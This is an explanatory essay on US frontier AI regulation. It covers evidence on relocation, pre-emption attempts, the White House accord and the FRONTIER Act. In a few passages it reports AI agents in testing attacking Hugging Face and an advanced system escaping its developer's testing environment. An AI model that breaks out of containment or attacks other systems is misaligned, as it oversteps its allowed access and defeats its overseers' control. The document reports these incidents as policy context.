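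State regulation hasn't quite been a race to the bottom. New York didn't offer laxer rules than California to attract AI labs, and Illinois later added audits. Under Vogel's theory, standards would rise more clearly if California adopted a strict law and kept it.

### Evidence from privacy and pollution rules

Nobody has yet measured how frontier AI laws affect where companies train models, because the laws are too new and cover too few companies. The closest studies are about other kinds of regulation, and they find costs.

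The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a working paper from the same year by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital investment in European and American technology companies before and after that date. The number of weekly deals in Europe fell by about 18% relative to the US, and the average deal size fell by about 40%.

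The comparison with America is useful because it controls for changes that affected both places. But the study covers only the first few months after GDPR took effect, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. It also measures investment rather than relocation, and European startups might have raised less money, or never have existed, without any company moving elsewhere. And GDPR applies to hundreds of thousands of businesses of every size, while the main duties in SB 53 apply to a handful of rich ones.

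*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 study by Rebecca Janßen and three other economists, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. This is stronger evidence that strict rules can discourage releases, especially by small developers. But most of the apps had few users, and some may have disappeared because they mistreated people's data, which the law was meant to prevent.

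Economists have long studied whether strict rules move factories. According to the *pollution haven* hypothesis, strict environmental rules push dirty industries to places with lax ones. Michael Greenstone tested a version of this within the United States in his 2002 paper *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*. Under the Clean Air Act, counties with dirtier air face stricter rules on factories. Between 1972 and 1987, these counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries, compared with other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, which would make the national loss smaller.

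Arik Levinson and M. Scott Taylor found a similar pattern across borders in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008). Among 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986, those whose pollution costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concludes that such effects are real but generally small compared with other influences on where companies produce, such as labour costs and distance to customers.

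These studies are a good guide to where data centres will go, because a gas turbine comes under the air quality rules of the place where it stands, and Greenstone's results suggest that companies respond to such rules. But these studies are a poor guide to the effects of frontier laws. A steelmaker that moved to a laxer county no longer had to follow the stricter county's factory rules, even if it still sold steel there. A developer that moves its cluster from California to Texas still has to follow SB 53 when it sells to Californians. The comparison would hold only if California regulated the computers themselves. SB 1047 came closest to this by placing duties on the operators of large clusters, but SB 53 dropped those duties.

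### Products withheld from Europe

Withheld releases are the best evidence that developers do respond to strict rules. These are well-known cases from 2023 to 2025.

| Product | First American release | EU release | Rules at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
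| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | September 2024 | Licence excluded users based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |

Europeans usually got the product after a wait of several months or, for Meta AI, a year and a half. The earlier calculation would predict this, because a large market is rarely worth giving up, even if launching there takes longer. Meta's image models are the exception, but they also fit the calculation, because Meta gave them away and so had little direct revenue to lose.

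These delays came from rules on personal data and competition, not from the AI Act's duties on frontier models, which began in August 2025. Those rules can stop a company from using its data or designing its product as it wants, so they are harder to meet than a duty to write a safety framework. In December 2024, OpenAI also held back Sora, its video generator, from the EU as well as from Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply.

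The table isn't a fair sample, because journalists report delays and ignore products that launch everywhere on the same day. But it shows that a strict law can leave people without a useful product for a while. For a law about catastrophic risk, a delay may sometimes be the intended result. Nothing in the table shows that training moved. Meta withheld its models from Europeans after training them, which didn't require moving its computers.

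### Competition with China

Opponents of SB 1047 also argued that it would help China. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website claiming the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". Midha compared the bill to America waging war on itself while its adversaries carried on. This argument concerns how fast the whole country develops AI, so it could be true even if no company left California.

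A law could end America's lead only if it slowed the best American developers significantly relative to the size of that lead. In the example above, SB 53 takes up the time of 20 employees, which seems unlikely to decide a contest between countries. A law that often delayed releases by months might decide it, and supporters of such a law should acknowledge that drawback. They could reply that delaying a model's release needn't stop the company from training the next one.

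China also regulates its developers, and since 2023 its measures on generative AI have required companies to submit public chatbots for a security assessment before launch. SB 1047 made no exception for foreign developers, although Lekas warned that they would gain because they wouldn't have to meet California's standards. A Chinese company that sold a covered model to Californians would have had the same duties as OpenAI, but the state would have found it much harder to collect a fine from a company in China.

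Some safety rules may even protect an American lead. If spies steal a model's weights, their country gets the result of a billion-dollar training run for almost nothing. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU requires them to have adequate protection. A developer has its own reasons to guard its weights, but it may spend less on security than would be best for the country, because some of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

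In a 2024 letter, OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason for federal rules instead of state ones. But a federal law with the same duties would raise the same concern about slowing developers. Competition favours federal rules only if several state laws would slow developers more than one national law, or if federal officials would write better rules because they know more about China's progress. The first reason is weak for now because the three state laws enacted so far are so similar. The second is stronger, since no state has intelligence agencies to tell it how far ahead American developers are.

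## Federal attempts to block state laws without replacing them

In 2025 and 2026, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried several times to stop states from enforcing AI laws. None of these attempts would have replaced state safety duties for frontier developers with federal ones. For a safety advocate, losing the state duties without a federal replacement is one of the worse outcomes that a light state law is supposed to forestall.

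### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have exempted general laws that treat AI like any other product. No state had a frontier AI law yet, and SB 53 was still before California's Legislature.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which needs a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they are mainly about policy rather than the budget. So in his committee's text of 5 June, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the ban to $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium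 from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. BEAD helps states extend high-speed internet, and a state that wanted a share of the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

Divided equally, the money came to $10 million a state, an amount California could have turned down without much difficulty. Opponents feared that the text also endangered broadband money already promised to states, but Cruz's side denied this.

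Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies made the moratorium their top priority, and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025)). The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all fifty states. The Republicans among them mostly defended the states' right to govern themselves. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors' letter to Congress. Democrats objected mainly to removing state protections when Congress had no replacement. Parents whose children had died after online harms made the same argument (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

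Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the moratorium would block state laws on children's safety and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted some of these laws if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Almost any safety rule burdens somebody, so the exemption might have protected very little. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal because she thought technology companies could still use it to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She wanted Congress to pass its own rules on these subjects before it blocked state laws.

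In the early hours of 1 July, Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, moved to delete the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the margin overstates the opposition. Once his deal with Blackburn had collapsed, senators gained nothing by voting for a measure that was going to fail. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Democrats united against the moratorium, four Republican defections were enough to defeat it.

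Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying to block state AI laws. That autumn Republican leaders looked for a way to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected. Mondaq's *White House Executive Order Moves To Restrict State AI Legislation* describes both decisions to leave out pre-emption as bipartisan.

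### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws about a week later. In the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he complains that state laws form a patchwork, that some force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate beyond their state's borders. He singles out only Colorado's AI Act. Since a president can't pre-empt state laws alone, he gave federal agencies a series of tasks.

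| Agency | Task | Deadline | Known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Task force set up on 9 January; department took part in suits over laws in Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no list by late April |
| Commerce Department | Deny some broadband money to listed states | 11 March 2026 | Depends on the list |
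| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Statement proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list appears | Depends on the list |

The task force could base its cases on interstate commerce, existing federal regulations or any other ground the Attorney General chose. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told Roll Call that he thought these theories were mostly faulty (*State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order*, 2026). After the Supreme Court's pork ruling, it would be hard to win a commerce case against a California law that treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike. There are also hardly any federal regulations on frontier models for a state law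 to contradict.

The Justice Department's lawyers may have seen these problems. When they joined the suit over Colorado's law, their complaint didn't mention effects on other states, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) points out. In August they filed a statement in xAI's suit against Minnesota, which bans AI tools that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. xAI argues that the ban violates the First Amendment. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the ban, but objected that it goes further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

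Neither suit is about frontier safety. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as possible targets, but the Justice Department appears not to have challenged those laws or the Illinois one by December.

The First Amendment is probably a better ground than interstate commerce for any federal challenge to a state AI law. Trump asked the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways the Constitution forbids. Courts usually let a government make companies publish plain facts about their products, but they are stricter when a company has to give its views on a contested subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that a safety framework similarly requires it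 to explain how it judges disputed risks. California could reply that a framework describes the company's own practices, which the company chooses.

The Commerce Department's missing list held up much of the order. The department missed its March deadline, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a late-November review of a year of federal moves against state laws, mentions no list. Without one, nobody can say which states have lost their claim to broadband money, and the FCC's deadline doesn't start to run.

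The FCC's task matters most for frontier AI laws, because a federal disclosure standard would overlap directly with SB 53. But the FCC regulates communications such as telephone and radio, and Venzke questioned whether it has authority over AI.

The broadband condition put far more money at stake than Cruz's text. BEAD is worth $42.5 billion, and the order covers the money left after states have paid for their networks, about $21 billion according to Mondaq. The federal government can attach conditions to grants, but Congress has to authorise them clearly, and they must relate to the grant's purpose. Trump tried to establish that connection by telling the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting AI laws endanger broadband networks. Venzke objects that Congress created BEAD, so the executive has limited power to rewrite its terms. The Senate's vote strengthens that objection, since Congress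 had considered a similar condition and refused it.

The threat still led Virginia's legislators to hold back on AI bills in 2026, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). An unpublished list may deter states more than a published one, because every legislature has to guess whether its bill would qualify, and no state can sue over a designation that hasn't been made.

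The FTC's theory is the most unusual. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers. Under this theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers to reduce bias is ordering the developer to deceive its users, so federal law overrides the state law. On 1 July the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement applying the theory to laws like Colorado's 2024 act, which Colorado had repealed seven weeks earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

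The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no power to pre-empt state law. The theory also assumes that a duty to prevent discrimination forces a system to give false answers, but often it wouldn't. For example, an employer could comply by removing a question unrelated to the job. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would barely affect SB 53, because publishing a safety framework doesn't change a model's answers.

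### The March 2026 framework

Trump accepted in his order that only Congress could create a national standard, and he told two advisers to recommend one. The White House published the resulting *National Policy Framework for AI* (2026) on 20 March. It did propose some federal rules, such as parental controls for children's accounts and age checks on certain AI services.

Trump had told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, on most aspects of data centres, or on how states buy and use AI. The framework would have let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud. But it opposed state regulation of AI development, on the grounds that development is an interstate matter with consequences for national security. Enacting it would have ended SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. The framework proposed no federal duty to publish a safety framework or report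 incidents, so it would have replaced some state rules but removed those on catastrophic risk without a federal substitute.

Matt Schruers of the trade association CCIA said the White House's framework showed how urgent it is to advance American leadership in AI, Broadband Breakfast reports. EPIC called it "light on protection". Blackburn published the first bill text for a federal framework, a wide-ranging proposal that also covered platforms' liability and intellectual property. Congress did not enact the White House's recommendations in 2026.

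### Voluntary measures in place of a statute

Meanwhile, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, with classified tests run by the National Security Agency (NSA). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes this as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the final order, with its 30-day review window, a scaled-back version.

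The order addresses the objection that states lack the classified knowledge to judge dangerous models, because the NSA can design tests that a state office couldn't. But a developer can decline the review, and outsiders can't check classified results. The review also comes just before release, which is too late for some dangers. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face in July.

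On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four things, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
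- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both.

The accord's written terms go further than SB 53, which requires no audits and has no specific rule on monitoring models in training. However, a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called the promises "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Basu sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

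SB 53 can make such a promise enforceable if a large developer includes it in its published safety framework. Anyone who wants the companies to keep such promises therefore has a reason to preserve the state law.

The accord doesn't protect its signatories from state lawsuits either, because a voluntary pledge can't pre-empt state law. Seven weeks after OpenAI signed, California sued it for allegedly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The accord covers the same subject, although the suit is about incidents from before OpenAI signed.

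The accord leaves open whether its promises should become law "over time". In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the FTC chair, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since competitors would be agreeing on how to develop their products. Congress could avoid that problem by putting the standards in a statute.

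### Pressure on state legislators

The White House also lobbied states directly. In February 2026 its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-page memo opposing HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier safety bill in Utah. The office called the bill "unfixable" and gave no legal reasons. A Utah House committee had approved the bill weeks earlier. HB 286 resembled SB 53 but would also have required plans to protect children, a subject that Trump's order proposed to leave to the states.

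Fiefia later withdrew the bill, though he plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to Keith. The memo probably contributed, but other Utah Republicans may have had their own doubts.

MultiState reports similar pressure on Republicans in Florida. Democrats seem to have been less swayed by it. Loren Furman, who heads the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, said in February that she had seen little attention to the order in her state. Even some of Trump's allies resented the order. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told Roll Call there was a sense in Texas that Washington was punishing states for showing leadership. By June, states were regulating AI more than before, though with narrower bills than the ones governors had vetoed (Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*).

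In California, industry money may be a bigger obstacle to AI laws than the White House. Teri Olle, whose advocacy group co-sponsored SB 53, said technology executives and their allies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees to defeat candidates. The best known committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

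Bores's bill still had its ban on risky releases when the group targeted him, so the choice is weak evidence of how donors would treat a legislator who wrote a light law. Targeting him could nonetheless frighten other legislators away from frontier bills of any kind. The industry is also divided. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

### Did state laws provoke these attempts or defeat them?

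State laws may have provoked the federal government into trying to remove all safety law. If so, the forestalling argument failed badly from a safety advocate's point of view, because passing a light law made one of the worst outcomes more likely.

The dates don't fit this well for frontier laws. The House passed the moratorium four months before Newsom signed SB 53. Trump signed his order after SB 53 but eight days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and his example was Colorado's heavy use-based law. That law, together with hundreds of bills on other subjects, is a more obvious cause than one light disclosure law. But the memo about Utah shows that the White House opposed light frontier laws too. So a state can't count on a modest law to avoid federal opposition, even if such laws didn't start the campaign to block state regulation.

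A safety advocate should also accept some risk that a light state law will provoke a federal ban. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she values the light law at 1 and the states' freedom to pass stronger laws later at 5, and that the chance of a ban is 20% if no state acts. Without the light law, she expects 0.8 × 5 = 4. With it, she has 6 to lose, because a ban would remove both the law and the states' freedom to pass stronger ones. If the light law raised the chance of a ban to 30%, she would expect 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, so the law would still be worth passing. At 40%, she would expect 3.6, and it would not.

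The attempts may instead have failed because states had laws worth defending. There is good evidence for this when it comes to state AI laws in general. By Reason's count, nearly 100 were in force when the Senate voted, and Blackburn abandoned Cruz's deal because she feared for state protections. Attorneys general had laws to enforce, and parents could point to children whom such laws might have protected. Congress would have found it easier to block state AI laws if no state had yet passed one.

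But the senators who defeated the moratorium were defending other state laws, because no frontier safety law existed yet. SB 53 survived because they had already won. By the time Republicans turned to the defence bill to pre-empt state laws, SB 53 was law, and its supporters could argue that pre-emption would remove an existing safeguard. It is hard to tell how much this argument strengthened an opposition that had already won once.

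That coalition may not protect frontier laws next time. Cruz tried to win Blackburn over by exempting child safety, and Trump's order and framework made a similar exception. If Congress protects the laws that most opponents care about, a ban on state frontier laws will face much less resistance. On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework that preserves the states' power to protect consumers, workers and children, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Governors of both parties agreed that the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope. Catastrophic risk from frontier models fits that description, so the governors may be willing to give up the powers that California, New York and Illinois have used.

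## The FRONTIER Act, a federal standard offered in exchange for state powers

When the governors asked Congress for a national framework in November 2026, the House already had a bill to create one, negotiated by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The bill would take some powers away from the states but, unlike the moratorium of 2025, would in return place binding federal duties on frontier developers.

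Obernolte had supported that moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would back pre-emption. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model's cyberattack capabilities had persuaded her, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Their agreement gave him limits on state law and her federal rules, and they have since revised the terms, or proposed to, twice.

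### Three versions in six months

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft released on 4 June, would have forbidden states to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would have kept their general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and laws on how people use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The ban would have lasted three years. The draft's audit and transparency rules would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

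The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that most of the package became 11 bills, which cleared the House Science Committee in July. The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which its sponsors introduced on 23 July.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) no longer includes the three-year limit, although Saxena's September article still describes it. Neither the federal duties nor the limits on the states have an expiry date. The bill removes a narrower set of powers from the states, but the removal lasts until Congress changes the law.

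On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a third version, which would make the federal rules a minimum standard, so state laws that protect the public more would survive. She had not released the bill text ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

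As of 9 September, H.R. 9925 had not moved past referral to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It lapses when the present Congress ends in January, so any version considered after that will have to be a new bill.

### What the July bill would require

H.R. 9925 divides companies into three tiers. The lowest covers every frontier developer, defined as in the state laws. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, and "very large" if they earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Developers in the upper two tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

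The state laws use a single year's revenue instead, so they cover somewhat different companies. A startup that had spent $2 billion in three years but had only $60 million in revenue would count as large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $700 million on AI in three years would count as large in California, New York and Illinois but not under the federal bill.

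| Duty or power in H.R. 9925 | Who comes under it | Nearest state law | What the federal bill adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new model | Every frontier developer | SB 53 | Little |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | RAISE Act, SB 315 | Theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt |
| Safety framework | Large developers | SB 53 | Federal minimum requirements |
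| Ownership statement | Large developers | RAISE Act | Yearly renewal, with a federal office |
| Yearly audit of compliance | Large developers | SB 315 | Little |
| Outside review of whether safeguards are adequate | Very large developers | None that is compulsory | Licensed reviewers, reporting at least every six months |
| Emergency order to suspend a model | Every frontier developer | None | The power itself |

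The minimum requirements would fix a weakness of SB 53, which lets a developer comply with a framework that contains very little. Bullock's example is xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. Under H.R. 9925, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules on what a framework must contain.

The wider definition of an incident matters too. If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of learning of it, even though the attack injured nobody and the agents were still in testing. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said an advanced system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" and that such incidents shouldn't be kept secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER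 Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a developer that went 30 days without a required framework could owe $30 million.

The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but can't lower them, which works against the bill's purpose. If better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, only Congress could bring that company under the act.

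### Reviewers who judge the safeguards

The bill's yearly audit would check whether a developer has kept its own promises, as the Illinois audit does. Very large developers would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation* (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

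The process would go like this:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer says what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven days of that reply, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. The developer sends that opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

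If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The developer still pays the IVO, so the IVO has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Illinois. Bullock expects the Illinois system to decay as auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble, restrained only by the remote prospect of a lawsuit. The bill makes IVOs immune from nearly all suits over catastrophes and relies instead on the threat of losing their licence. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored it. This threat should be a stronger incentive than a lawsuit, provided the department is willing to revoke licences.

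The IVO must apply an odd standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Read literally, this standard could allow a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss is only $50 billion. Most people would want a much lower limit on the risk. A firm of safety engineers is also poorly placed to estimate a model's economic benefits.

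It is also unclear what happens if the developer disagrees with the IVO. Bullock criticised the June draft because it penalised developers that failed to hire a reviewer but did not clearly penalise those that ignored the review. The July bill only partly fixes this. It requires the developer to reply to each recommendation but does not expressly require the developer to carry it out, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

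### Orders to suspend a model

The emergency power is the Act's largest addition to what the states have done. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part, if he finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. He normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order lasts 90 days and needs written findings, and each renewal needs new ones. A model could therefore be out of use for 135 days before the first renewal. Courts couldn't intervene until the Secretary issued a final order, except on constitutional claims. Violating an order could bring a penalty of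 $10 million a day, or up to ten years in prison if the violation was deliberate.

The same section also limits the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock left open whether the decision was wise, but objected that the government had improvised it on doubtful authority and without due process. A developer who remembers that episode might find the section reassuring.

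Its usefulness depends on the Secretary. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, who was Secretary when Bullock wrote, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

### What the states would give up

The July clause covers three functions:

- making developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks
- requiring outsiders to audit or verify how they do so
- making developers report safety incidents to the state.

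No state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting children, and rules on what state governments buy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

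The FRONTIER Act would remove the central duties of all three state laws, including the frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and Illinois audits. SB 53's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers would probably survive, because it doesn't make the developer disclose anything. That is fortunate, because H.R. 9925 dropped the June draft's whistleblower section. New York could probably still collect its ownership statements, and California's suit against OpenAI would probably go ahead because it rests on general laws.

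The word "new" makes even the bill's main effect somewhat uncertain. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 aren't new, especially because the July bill omits the June draft's ban on laws that "continue in effect". The summary makes clear that the sponsors meant the opposite, but it wouldn't be part of the statute.

The clause also protects every company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. If a small firm trained a specialised biology model that could help someone design a virus, the bill would require nothing of the firm, and a state couldn't make it disclose how it manages that risk.

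The clause does not plainly forbid a state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A court might still find that the ban obstructs Congress's purposes, but the bill as written blocks the light laws that states have passed more clearly than the heavy one that developers feared most.

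The bill would create a temporary gap, because pre-emption would begin at once but large developers would have a year to publish a framework. If the President signed it on 1 March 2027, California would immediately lose the power to enforce its framework rules, and the federal ones wouldn't bind anyone until March 2028. The government would have until 28 August 2027 to set up the channel for incident reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked Congress in a statement carried by Capitol Releases to leave state laws in place until their replacements are ready. Congress could easily make that amendment, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

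States would keep a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for federal penalties, though a suit by the US Attorney General would take priority. However, states would opt in under federal regulations that the bill says the Under Secretary "may" write, so an administration that disliked state involvement could choose not to write them.

### One state rule under each version

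A state might require frontier developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt.

| Version | Federal deadline | What happens to the state rule |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | 15 days | Probably blocked for models in testing, uncertain for released models; returns after three years |
| July bill | 72 hours | Blocked until Congress changes the law |
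| November summary | Not yet known | Survives if it protects the public more than the federal rule |

The June draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment. A rule requiring a report about an unreleased model would probably fall under the ban, while one requiring a report about a model already on sale might count as regulating what happens after deployment. Saxena reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace the frontier laws of all three states, so this split was presumably unintended. If the ban applied, officials could have learned of a theft 12 days later than under the state's own rule.

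The July bill would override the state rule, but the federal reporting deadline and list of incidents are at least as strict, so the state would lose very little when the bill passes. It would, however, lose the power to change the rule in response to later events. For example, if nobody reported an accident in time, the state could not shorten the deadline to 24 hours.

A federal floor would clearly save a 24-hour state rule covering the same incidents. It isn't clear whether a floor would save the 72-hour rule if the federal deadline stayed at 72 hours. Broadband Breakfast says that more protective state laws would survive, and Politico says that the bill would pre-empt only less stringent ones, but a state rule that matches the federal one is neither more protective nor less stringent.

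If the floor keeps the July bill's duties, it would also preserve less of the existing state laws than its supporters may expect. SB 53's 15-day deadline and its requirement of injury are both weaker than the federal version. New York's deadline is strict enough, but it uses the weaker definition. A floor would mainly preserve the states' freedom to write stronger laws later.

### Who would accept the trade

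Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but said Congress should not pass it as written. He supported the framework mainly because he thinks that serious AI regulation may become necessary within ten years, perhaps within two, and that only the federal government could carry it out. He argued that the government should start building the expertise now because doing so would take years.

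Bullock objected to the pre-emption clause. No federal statute has used the words "specifically regulating" to displace state law, so courts would have to work out what the words mean. He expected judges to look at a law's effect and not just its wording. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which Congress had told states not to do. (California's pork law later survived because no federal statute pre-empted it.) On that reading, a rule on child-safe chatbots might be pre-empted if companies could satisfy it only by changing how they train models. Several laws that have nothing to do with catastrophe, such as California's rule on disclosing training data, would be pre-empted too.

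He worried even more about the deal's effect on laws that states hadn't written yet. Because state laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, the deal might lock in the rules of 2026 while AI kept improving.

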